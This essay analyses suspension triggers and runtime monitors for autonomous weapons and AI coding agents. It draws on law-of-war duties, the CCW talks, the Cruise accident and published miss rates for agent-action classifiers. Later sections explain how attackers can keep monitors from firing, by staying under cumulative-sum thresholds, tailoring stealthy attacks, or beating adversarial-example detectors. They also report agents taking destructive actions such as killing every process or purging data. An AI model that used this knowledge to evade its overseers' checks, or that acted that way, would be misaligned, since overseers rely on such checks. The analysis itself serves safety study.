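A soldier who sees through a rifle sight that the target is a child can hold fire. When a weapon flies autonomously, such information may reach only its software. For example, an armed drone's camera might record a red cross on the roof of a vehicle while its software is programmed to detect only the outline of a tank. The evidence would be in the drone's memory, but no person would have seen it and the software would have no category for it. A lawyer could argue that the vehicle's protected status never became apparent, so the duty to suspend never arose.

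That argument seems too convenient. If attackers are responsible for what they reasonably should have known, a commander who sends such a drone where ambulances drive accepted that risk at launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, describes the customary form of the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. But what is feasible in flight depends on how engineers built the weapon. If the lack of an abort function excused the attacker, a state could escape the duty by buying cheaper weapons without one.

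The duty therefore affects weapon design, although Article 57 does not mention software. A weapon that may have to suspend an attack needs to be able to monitor the relevant facts, break off the attack, and then go somewhere it will do no harm.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about law

A drone's video shows a soldier raising both arms. He may be surrendering, waving to a friend or about to throw something. This is doubt about a fact, and a closer picture or ten more seconds of video may resolve it. A low confidence score can sometimes reveal this doubt, though it has the same weaknesses as all such scores.

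Doubt about what a rule means can remain even when the facts are clear. In February 2007, an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men they were pursuing wanted to surrender. According to military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft and that the men were still valid targets. The crew killed them. The Protocol protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and makes no exception for aircraft. The doubt presumably arose because a helicopter crew often has no way to take prisoners. A vision model could have recognised the surrender with a confidence score of 0.99, in which case a trigger based on low confidence would not have activated.

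Weighing harm against advantage is also difficult because commanders can agree on the facts and still reach different judgments. If an enemy headquarters occupies the ground floor of a building and six civilians live above it, two conscientious commanders may disagree about whether six deaths would be excessive. The advantage also depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may trap a retreating army in the morning but achieve nothing by the afternoon, when the army has crossed, even though the bridge looks the same on camera at both times.

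Software might detect some legal doubt indirectly. Engineers could train several models on past decisions by military lawyers and set a trigger to fire when the models disagree. This could catch the kind of case that has divided lawyers before, if armed forces keep good enough records of the lawyers' disagreements. It would miss new kinds of case and cases where the lawyers had all made the same mistake.

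### What measurable stand-ins miss

No sensor measures whether an attack is lawful, so designers have to use indicators that often correlate with lawfulness. The most familiar is a list of protected sites. The software compares the aiming point with the coordinates of hospitals, schools and monuments, and suspends the attack if there is a match.

Such a check would probably have helped in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, when an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US military's no-strike list. According to US Central Command's investigation, the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and equipment failures then cut off much of their communication. They sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters, but nobody there realised in time that these matched an entry on the list.

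An automatic check needs an accurate position and a current list on board. It protects only registered places, so it would miss a clinic that opened in a cellar yesterday. The check can also stop a lawful attack, for instance if the enemy has moved artillery into an empty school. That error does relatively little harm, because a person can review the target and decide.

A trigger that counts civilians in view responds to what is happening now, but it can miss whole groups because people who are hidden are usually hidden together. If a vision model finds 90% of people in the open and its errors are independent, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing all four members of a family in a street, but it will certainly miss all four if they are in a cellar. The model also has to tell civilians from fighters without uniforms, and when it labels a civilian as a fighter, the trigger misses that person.

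The number of visible civilians that makes a weapon stop is also a legal choice. Stopping for even one is stricter than proportionality, which permits some civilian harm, though a commander may well want the stricter rule. Setting the threshold at four means accepting up to three civilian deaths for any target, whether it is an abandoned truck or a rocket launcher about to fire on a city.

The time since a person last assessed the target is the easiest of these quantities to measure. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while, which makes it a military objective, and goes back to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. Suppose that an army borrows buses for an average of two hours, and that a loan is equally likely to end at any moment. If a bus was carrying soldiers when an officer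 assessed it, the probability that it has returned to civilian use after a time *t* is

$$P(\text{civilian again})=1-e^{-t/T}$$

where *T* is the average length of a loan. After ten minutes the probability is 8%, and after half an hour it is 22%. A tank is still a tank after half an hour, so one time limit cannot suit both. A soldier can surrender in two seconds, and no useful timer is that short. A clock doesn't measure the quality of the assessment either. An officer who glances at a frozen picture and confirms the target resets the timer as thoroughly as one who has studied it for ten minutes.

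All three checks together would catch more problems than any one alone, but they would still miss an unregistered clinic in a cellar if an officer had looked at the roof above it five minutes earlier.

### Can a commander make the judgement beforehand?

Some critics of autonomous weapons conclude that a machine that picks its own targets cannot be used lawfully, because it cannot make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require. Trumbull agrees that these duties belong to people, who can't delegate them to machines. But he argues that such a weapon can still be used lawfully, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch by choosing where, when and against what it may act.

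He tests the argument on an imaginary drone that circles over an area and dives into enemy armoured vehicles. It recognises 99% of them, but also mistakes 10% of school buses for armoured vehicles. If *b* is the number of buses it meets for each armoured vehicle, the share of its attacks that hit buses is

$$\frac{0.10\,b}{0.99+0.10\,b}$$

| Buses met per armoured vehicle | Share of attacks that hit a bus |
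|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1% |

The drone and its software are the same in every row, so the fifty-fold difference in the share of wrongful attacks comes only from the surroundings. A commander may know about the surroundings from maps, school timetables and local reports, none of which are available to the drone.

Trumbull proposes that the commander launch the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are parked. In a town, the operator could also choose a smaller warhead. These limits are simple enough to test, and they probably prevent more deaths than a somewhat better vision model would.

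Their weakness is that the commander's assumptions may become false. In a war, school buses carry evacuees, often at night, and families sleep in schools. If an evacuation begins at two in the morning, the drone's situation shifts from the bottom row of the table to the top, but its confidence scores may not change.

The drone correctly recognises nine buses out of ten, so it can count them. If the commander expected no more than two buses a night, a trigger in the software can suspend the permission to attack when the drone recognises a third. The trigger checks a fact on which the commander's legal judgement depended, and does not have to judge whether an attack is lawful. Checking such facts is probably the most that a suspension trigger can contribute to compliance with the law of war.

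Even this trigger may come too late. The drone has a 10% chance of mistaking each bus for a target, so the chance that it attacks a bus before recognising three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Suspending after it recognises the first bus would reduce the chance to 10%, but would also end the mission on many ordinary nights.

Another objection is that limits fixed before launch cannot account for what attackers learn later, which is the subject of Article 57(2)(b). Trumbull replies that long-range weapons have always had this problem, because circumstances can change between launch and impact. The comparison works well for a short mission against a target a person has chosen, but less well for his other example, a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours. A tank it finds may be in an empty field or a crowded street, and the commander has to approve both possibilities before launch.

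### Removing the hardest cases

In a working paper, the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, the use in which doubt is hardest to resolve. It finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects only if they are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus or a bridge can quickly become or stop being a military objective depending on its use or location, so a person would have to decide on each attack. Earlier drafts in the UN negotiations contained this restriction, but it was gone by July 2026. The ICRC has also proposed limits on how long, over what area and on what scale an autonomous weapon may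 operate.

Like the American clause on lost communications, these rules are attractive because they do not depend on a detector. A weapon that may never target people doesn't need to recognise a surrender by a soldier on foot. The restriction to military objects would prevent the error with the borrowed bus, but it would not protect Trumbull's school bus, which the drone attacks because it looks like an armoured vehicle. It also would not help when a real tank is parked among civilians.

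An army might object that a ban on targeting people would rule out an automatic gun in a fenced strip that civilians never enter. US policy allows such weapons but is stricter about them than about weapons aimed at objects. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from review by senior officials, but only if they fire at "materiel targets", such as incoming missiles.

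### From a legal duty to a requirement

The directive also requires a weapon that cannot keep within its commander's limits to stop or ask an operator, which turns part of the duty to suspend into something engineers can build. The rule does not mention doubt. A weapon can follow most of it using a clock and a map, and the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" could include a maximum number of buses if someone specifies that number.

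Even a time limit must account for how long an attack takes. If permission to attack ends at 02:00 and the final dive takes 20 seconds, the weapon must start its dive by 01:59:40. A target moving at 15 metres a second covers 300 metres in that time, so the weapon must also not attack any vehicle that is within 300 metres of the boundary and driving towards it.

The directive requires controls that show a trained operator which actions the system will take and which it leaves to the operator, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. One of its AI principles calls for the ability to deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". A weapon the department has already approved needs a new senior review if its targets, its surroundings or the enemy's likely countermeasures differ substantially from those in the approval.

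The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI, such as a clock, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on requirements for the parts that do, such as a vision model. A trigger such as the bus count involves both. The directive also requires the Under Secretary to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous weapons, but it doesn't set any itself.

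The Pentagon's testing office covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in DoD Manual 5000.101, which dates from December 2024. Statistics alone make such tests demanding. To show with 95% confidence that a trigger misses fewer than a share *m* of the cases it is meant to catch, testers need *n* independent trials without a single miss, where

$$(1-m)^n\le 0.05$$

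To show with 95% confidence that a trigger's miss rate is below 1%, testers need 299 independent trials with no misses. For a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. If the trigger is meant to recognise surrender, the trials have to include people who raise their hands, drop their weapons, wave cloth or lie wounded, by day and by night. The result applies only to conditions like those tested.

Testers cannot solve the problem of proportionality by running more trials. They can calculate a miss rate only if they know the right answer for each trial, and if experienced commanders disagree about whether six deaths would be excessive, there is no agreed answer to compare with the trigger's. Testers can check whether a weapon stops when it detects a fourth civilian, but that doesn't show whether four was the right limit.

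NSPM-11 ordered an update to the 2023 directive, but there was no public report of it by early October, so the 2023 version is still the latest published one that engineers can design to.

### What the UN talks have settled

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, an expert group under the convention adopted a final report with the elements of a possible agreement.

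Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the result a week later at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. The report describes lethal autonomous weapons and confirms that the law of war applies to them. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with that law, and lists measures to reduce risk. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece had preferred the earlier wording of the phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

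The description covers any weapon that *is capable of* selecting and engaging targets by itself. Just before the adoption, the chair explained that it doesn't matter what purpose a state designed the weapon for, according to another United Nations transcript. A designer therefore probably can't take a weapon out of the category by adding a trigger that normally keeps its autonomous mode switched off. The description excludes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group that the people responsible for the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category, such as all tanks, and the machine picks the individual tank, the weapon counts as autonomous.

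Negotiators removed several provisions that would have given engineers more guidance. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethics, or to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames a few states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The Pentagon's own directive requires military AI to be "traceable" and "reliable", which closely match two of the deleted terms.

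In August the ICRC had called it essential that a weapon's functions for identifying and attacking targets be adequately predictable and reliable. In the chair's summary, the remaining requirement is that people *can* understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A day before the adoption, when he presented a draft to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said he had chosen this wording because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. But a weapon could meet this standard if its engineers understood it and the officer launching it did not, even though the officer has to set the limits that its triggers enforce.

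Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. It stated that the provisions containing the word "must" only reflect duties a state already has, so a country outside Additional Protocol I takes on no new duties. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, which is essentially Trumbull's position. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that each state should choose its own form of human control, and Austria warned that many different national approaches could undermine the law.

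Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, 70 of them parties to the convention, which is a majority but not the required consensus. Anews reported that the review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, either of which can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

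## Can a system notice that it is behaving unexpectedly?

The Pentagon wants to be able to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, but a runtime monitor can only compare what the machine does with a description someone supplied in advance, not with what anyone intended. The description may be a physical envelope (limits on quantities such as speed, height and position), a written rule, such as a ban on a certain command, or a prediction. With a prediction, the monitor calculates what the machine should do next and checks whether its behaviour differs.

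### Envelopes, rules and predictions

NASA's Safeguard, a unit that a drone carries in addition to its autopilot, enforces an envelope. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, the unit estimates where the drone would come down if its flight ended now, so it can act before the drone crosses a boundary. It would catch a drone heading out of its area whether the cause was a gust, a jammed rudder or a programming error. It would not react to a drone flying through a crowd at head height inside that area unless someone had also set a minimum height.

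*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested rules on four coding agents, programs that use language models to write and run software by themselves. In some runs, a separate program called a gate checked the agent's requests to the system it was working on and blocked forbidden ones. One agent tried to clear a lock on a calendar service with a command that purges data, and the gate blocked it seven times. The gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps. Without the gate, and with only a neutral instruction file, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. But a rule against the purge command would not stop an agent with permission to delete appointments from deleting them one by one.

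The best example of a prediction check comes from an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by the company Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. According to a law firm's report quoted in The Autopian, it could have moved as much as 100 feet but stopped after 20 because its left rear wheel, spinning on the woman's leg, was turning at a different speed from the others. The software classified the mismatch as a failed speed sensor and shut the car down. If she had been lying clear of the wheels, they would have turned normally, and this check probably would not have stopped the car.

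### The surprise nobody wrote down

When the Cruise car pulled over, it was doing what its designers expected. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software chose its response based on the characteristics of the collision, including the point of impact. The car would pull out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others. Cruise acknowledged that the car had classified a frontal impact as a side impact. A monitor that compared the car's next movements with the specification for a side impact would have detected no discrepancy.

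The main difficulty with any trigger on unexpected behaviour is that the monitor needs a description of expected behaviour, and that description leaves out hazards nobody thought of. These make up a large share of the hazards that remain, because the people who write the description have usually already dealt with the ones they foresaw, by changing the design or adding a trigger. Foreseen hazards can still do harm. For example, a motor can fail despite every precaution, but a monitor with a description of normal motor behaviour will detect the failure.

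Designers also cannot solve the problem by listing every permitted command, because the same command can have different physical results in different circumstances. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this the action-consequence gap. "Pull over", for example, is almost always harmless. To specify when it isn't, the designers would have had to list the circumstances as well, including a person under the car.

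Learned behaviour is harder still to describe. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that failures of AI weapons in unfamiliar settings can be difficult to detect because the models are partly opaque. One of its examples is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A drone with such a model could otherwise behave as described, flying its route perfectly and sending a correctly formatted list of targets.

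### What coarse limits can catch

However, a monitor can often work without identifying what has gone wrong. Cruise's wheel check misdiagnosed the problem and still stopped the car. Coarse limits on speed, area, force or spending don't need a diagnosis either, because they restrict how much harm a failure can do whatever its cause.

Suppose a drone cannot exceed 15 metres a second and its permission to fly its route lapses after 30 seconds without renewal. It can then travel at most 450 metres after the last renewal before the fallback starts. Flight planners can allow for that distance without knowing which part of the software might fail. Similarly, a purchasing agent with a daily spending limit of $200 can lose no more than that in a day, whether it misreads an invoice or places the same order forty times.

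But a system can cause harm while staying within its limits. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car was moving at 7.7 miles an hour, about as fast as a person runs, so no ordinary speed limit would have stopped it.

A stricter limit for the minutes after a collision could have done so. For instance, the car might have had to stay still until a person had checked its surroundings. This rule would have worked without any concept of a trapped pedestrian, but it would also have left cars blocking the road after even a scraped mirror, sometimes in front of an ambulance or on a railway crossing. Cruise had its cars pull over partly to avoid such disruption.

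Coarse limits therefore work well against harms that grow with something measurable, but much less well against a single bad decision. When the hypothetical reconnaissance drone nominates the wrong vehicle, it does not exceed any limit on speed, area or force. A cap of ten nominations an hour would limit the number of mistakes, but the first one would still reach the officer's list.

### Monitors that fail with the machine

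After the impact, the woman fell out of view of the Cruise car's lidar, the laser sensor it used to detect objects, so a second program reading the same lidar would have missed her too. Fox Business also reports that the car failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A monitor using the same incorrect location would also have indicated that the car still had to move over. The wheel sensors were useful because they measured something different from the lidar and the location system.

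A monitor can miss many more errors when it shares sensors and training data with the system it checks. Suppose a system gets 1% of its decisions wrong and its monitor misses 5% of errors. If the two fail independently, an error gets past both in 1 decision of 2,000. But if the monitor uses the same camera and similar training data, it may miss 60% of the system's errors, and then an error gets through about once in 167 decisions. Testers who plant errors at random may still measure a miss rate of 5%, because planted errors differ from the ones the system makes. Testers need to check the monitor against the system's own mistakes.

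A monitor that runs on separate hardware can still share assumptions with the system it checks. Two teams could build a car and its monitor with different sensors and software, and both assume that the space under a car is empty.

Independence also has drawbacks. The Safeguard prototype weighs about a pound, according to Tech Briefs, although NASA had not tried to make the hardware lighter. That weight would be negligible on an airliner, but a small drone that can lift a kilogram would lose nearly half its payload. The unit can be set up to avoid relying on satellite positioning alone, but it then needs a second source of position. The unit itself can also fail and end a flight that was going well.

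The more serious limitation of an independent monitor is the range of things it can check. Safeguard checks positions against boundaries and is simple enough for engineers to verify its algorithms mathematically, but it cannot tell whether a vehicle is a tank. A monitor able to do that would need to be nearly as capable as the model it checks, and its designers would probably build it from a similar model.

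### When a coding agent stops to ask

Developers of coding agents use this last approach, and they publish more figures on it than weapon makers do. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Both can stop without being told to, and in both a second model can block actions the first one proposes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often Claude Code stops by itself. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, on the most complex tasks the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

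Most of these stops had little to do with danger. When Anthropic used a Claude model to classify the reasons, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or diagnostic information, and only 11% to get approval before an action. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. In the experiment with the gate, Claude Code asked a person in 11 of 180 steps. Neither study measured how often the agent should have asked but didn't. A designer would need that figure before relying on the agent to suspend itself.

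The second model is meant to catch some of those occasions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that may read files and edit those inside its project without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the proposed action. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could sway the decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which may contain hostile instructions. This gives the classifier some independence, although it is another Claude model. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

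By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Codex has a similar reviewer, which checks only requests to leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped and asked the user.

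After a single denial, each agent is told to look for a safer approach, but repeated denials suspend it. Claude Code stops and calls a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is present, the process ends. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives Codex's limit as three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in one turn.

The second half of each rule matters for long sessions. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4%, so an agent that did nothing wrong would collect 20 denials after about 5,000 actions on average and then stop. Codex's moving window avoids this. At the 1% denial rate in OpenAI's sample, a window of 50 reviews would contain half a denial on average, however long the turn lasts. Both rules count only denials, so a harmful action that the checker approves doesn't move either agent closer to stopping.

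### How often the checks are wrong

Four tests had very different results. Two appear in the original description of auto mode and the work by Trębacz and colleagues. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a third, which used planted commands, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a fourth, an outside test.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
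|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that went too far and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, 1,053 planted commands | 11% | not reported |
| Codex, synthetic harmful actions and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, 253 actions in the outside test | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On its own, a quick first check missed only 6.6% of the harmful actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic added a slower second check of the flagged actions, accepting more misses in order to remove nearly all the false blocks.

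In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier would treat the request as permission. This is the specification problem again, because the description of expected behaviour was one short sentence that didn't mention history.

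The outside test seems to have concentrated on this weakness. Its scenarios varied how many objects an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Some of the 253 actions were of kinds that never reach the classifier, but among the 160 that were supposed to reach it, the classifier still missed 70% of the harmful ones. A Claude model, with human verification, judged which actions exceeded the user's authority, and another judge might have judged some of them differently. Neither 17% nor 81% is a general error rate for auto mode, because the rate depends on how often users leave their wishes unclear.

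Human approval may not do better unless the reviewer is careful. In Anthropic's trial, paid testers caught only 13.6% of the planted commands, though they may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Permitted steps, irreversible result

All of these checks mainly examine one proposed action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this stopped being enough for a model that could work alone for very long periods. During internal use, OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may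 resume the work if the trigger was false.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier incidents. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the agent was allowed to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out.

A monitor of whole sequences also has to be fast. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That monitor reviewed actions after they had happened, which is useful for finding patterns but cannot prevent an irreversible action.

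Designers can sometimes calculate a physical machine's point of no return, such as how long a drone can circle while waiting for its link and still get home. They have no equivalent calculation for a coding agent. An agent can safely delete an old backup or overwrite the original as long as the other copy exists. Doing both destroys the data, but a check that considers each command by itself may approve both.

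This affects one of the more reassuring figures in Anthropic's study, that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. The researchers analysed each action separately and could not reconstruct the sequences, so they might have counted both steps in the example as reversible. Even if the figure is accurate, a session of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action, assuming the actions were independent.

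Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action *a* gets a score *ι* between 0 and 1 for how hard it would be to undo, and the system adds up the scores:

$$I_C(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\iota(a_j)$$

When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue. The agent must also submit its planned actions with their projected scores, because a total calculated only after each action would let the agent exceed the budget before pausing.

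A group of machines also needs a shared budget. In Sahoo's illustrative scenario, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5 each and a joint budget of 25. If every drone has used 3.2, the total is 25.6 and the whole group has to pause, even though each drone has more than a third of its own budget left.

The budget is a coarse limit that works well for small harms that accumulate steadily. But somebody has to assign the scores, and adding them is accurate only if the harm of one action does not depend on the others. If deleting the backup and overwriting the original score 0.1 each, the agent has used only 0.2 of a budget of 5 and keeps working, even though the two actions together destroy the data.

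## Can an adversary keep a trigger from firing?

A monitor's miss rate in accidents predicts very little about its miss rate in war, where people look for the cases it misses. For example, nobody arranged the Cruise accident so that the car's monitor would miss it.

Suppose the monitor on the imaginary reconnaissance drone missed 5% of the false position signals in its tests. If such signals occurred by accident, about one in 20 would get through. But an enemy who has captured a drone can try one false signal after another on its monitor and keep the first that works. With a 5% chance each time, this takes 20 attempts on average. Every other drone with the same software will probably miss that signal too, so the miss rate in the field approaches 100%, even though the monitor hasn't changed since the tests.

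Statistical guarantees have the same weakness. A conformal margin covers only cases like the recorded ones, and an attacker has no reason to supply those. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents that help with industrial maintenance, proves a limit on how often an agent will stop and ask a person, but only for clean data.

### The room under a threshold

In the cumulative-sum test, an attacker who keeps every deviation at or below the allowance *k* never raises the running total, and can also use up the limit *h* once. Since the total grows by at least the deviation minus *k* at every reading, the deviations over *n* readings without an alarm must satisfy

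$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\mu_0)\le h+kn$$

With the earlier settings of *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 7.35, an attacker can hide a total of about 37 units from the cumulative sum in a minute of readings. A single-reading threshold with the same rate of false alarms would let the attacker hide 3.72 units every second, or 223 in a minute, about six times as much.

How much the attacker gains from that room depends on how the drone navigates. Suppose one unit is 2 metres. If the drone compares its satellite position with a reference that the attacker can't influence, a false position can be wrong by little more than 1 metre on average over a long flight. However, motion sensors drift, so many navigation systems use the satellite position to correct them. If the software does this after every comparison, each reading measures only the error added since the last correction, and the undetected errors add up.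 The attacker can then shift the drone by 1 metre a second, and after ten minutes it may be 615 metres from where its software places it. Ordinary scatter in the readings would reduce that figure somewhat, because a careful attacker would have to allow for it.

### A test at a water plant

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, measured this hidden error on a real process. They assumed an attacker who knows the monitor's plant model, test and threshold. If the engineers lower the threshold, this attacker makes a smaller change, so the detection rate is zero at every setting and can't help anyone choose between monitors. The researchers replaced the detection rate with the greatest harm an undetected attack can do in a given time, and compared that harm with the average time between false alarms.

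Their test plant fills a room and purifies water in six stages. In one stage, a pump starts adding acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 damages the filters further on. The researchers began with crude attacks, such as a sensor that falsely reported a high pH so that the pump kept running. A cumulative-sum monitor with a simple model of the plant caught all of them. This 100% detection rate applied only to crude attacks, so the researchers kept testing.

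The researchers then tailored the attacks to the monitor. When the monitor used a linear model of the plant, an attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without raising an alarm. This took more than five minutes with their best nonlinear model. No model kept the pH above 5 indefinitely, so the better model only delayed the drop by about two minutes.

In another stage, the controller closes the inlet of a tank when the sensor reads 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker has to hide an error of 0.3 metres to spill water. Urbina and his co-authors ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. A single-reading threshold allowed large spills unless the researchers set it so tightly that false alarms became frequent. The cumulative sum prevented spills at a setting that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is a rough estimate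 because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms. Eight or nine false alarms a day might be acceptable in a plant with a control room, but a drone crew would probably find them harder to tolerate.

### Wrong and confident

No equation describes what a tank on a battlefield looks like, so a vision model has to learn this from examples. Small changes to an image can make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. A trigger that fires when the model's confidence is low will not fire in these cases.

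Many researchers therefore tried to build separate detectors for altered images. Carlini and Wagner examined ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and got past all of them. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know which defence was in use. The detectors relied on properties that supposedly set altered images apart from natural ones, but attacks could work without those properties.

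Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers an explanation for such failures. Suppose that a detector classifies an original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance *ε*, either rejects it or still gives the right label. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that withstands alterations up to *ε*/2 without rejecting anything:

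1. If the detector accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within *ε*/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image lies within *ε*/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts the original. Any image the search finds is at most *ε* from the original, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance.

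This gives a quick way to check whether a detector's claimed success rate is plausible. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifiers for a standard set of small images were right about 79% of the time if an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. A detector that succeeded 90% of the time against changes of 8 steps would imply a classifier that was right 90% of the time against changes of 4 steps, and nobody had come close to building one. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

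A practical detector could still exist where no practical classifier does, because the search in the proof's second step would take an impractical amount of computing. Tramèr doubts that this difference in computing helps much, because a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing, and his construction needs no additional data. The proof also compares a detector and a classifier that receive the same input. Adding a thermal camera gives both of them new information and may help both. The proof covers only alterations within a fixed distance of a real image, so it does not apply to a physical decoy such as an inflatable tank.

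Detectors have improved since then, at least against attackers who don't try to evade them. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from the same vision model: how strong its evidence is overall, how close it is to changing its answer, and whether the answer stays the same when the picture is flipped or cropped. In a comparison with 15 existing methods, it had the best average score on attacks aimed only at the vision model.

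An attacker who knows what type of detector is in use can evade it. In one experiment in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a detector that compared the vision model's internal features with their usual values caught 100% of the altered images. When the attack took the detector into account, the detector caught none. A second detector, fitted to different data, failed in the same way. Keeping thresholds secret is therefore a weak defence, because the attacker needed to know only the type of detector, not its settings.

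Testers should attack the monitor itself. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends doing this for every detector and publishing how well the attack worked, because an attack that fails for technical reasons makes any detector look strong.

### Changing the confidence and nothing else

An attacker doesn't need to change a model's answer if it is already wrong and only a low confidence score keeps the machine from acting on it. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered pictures so that a model's answer to a question about them stayed the same, word for word, but its confidence changed. They tested four models on three sets of questions and limited the change to the pictures to 8 steps out of 255.

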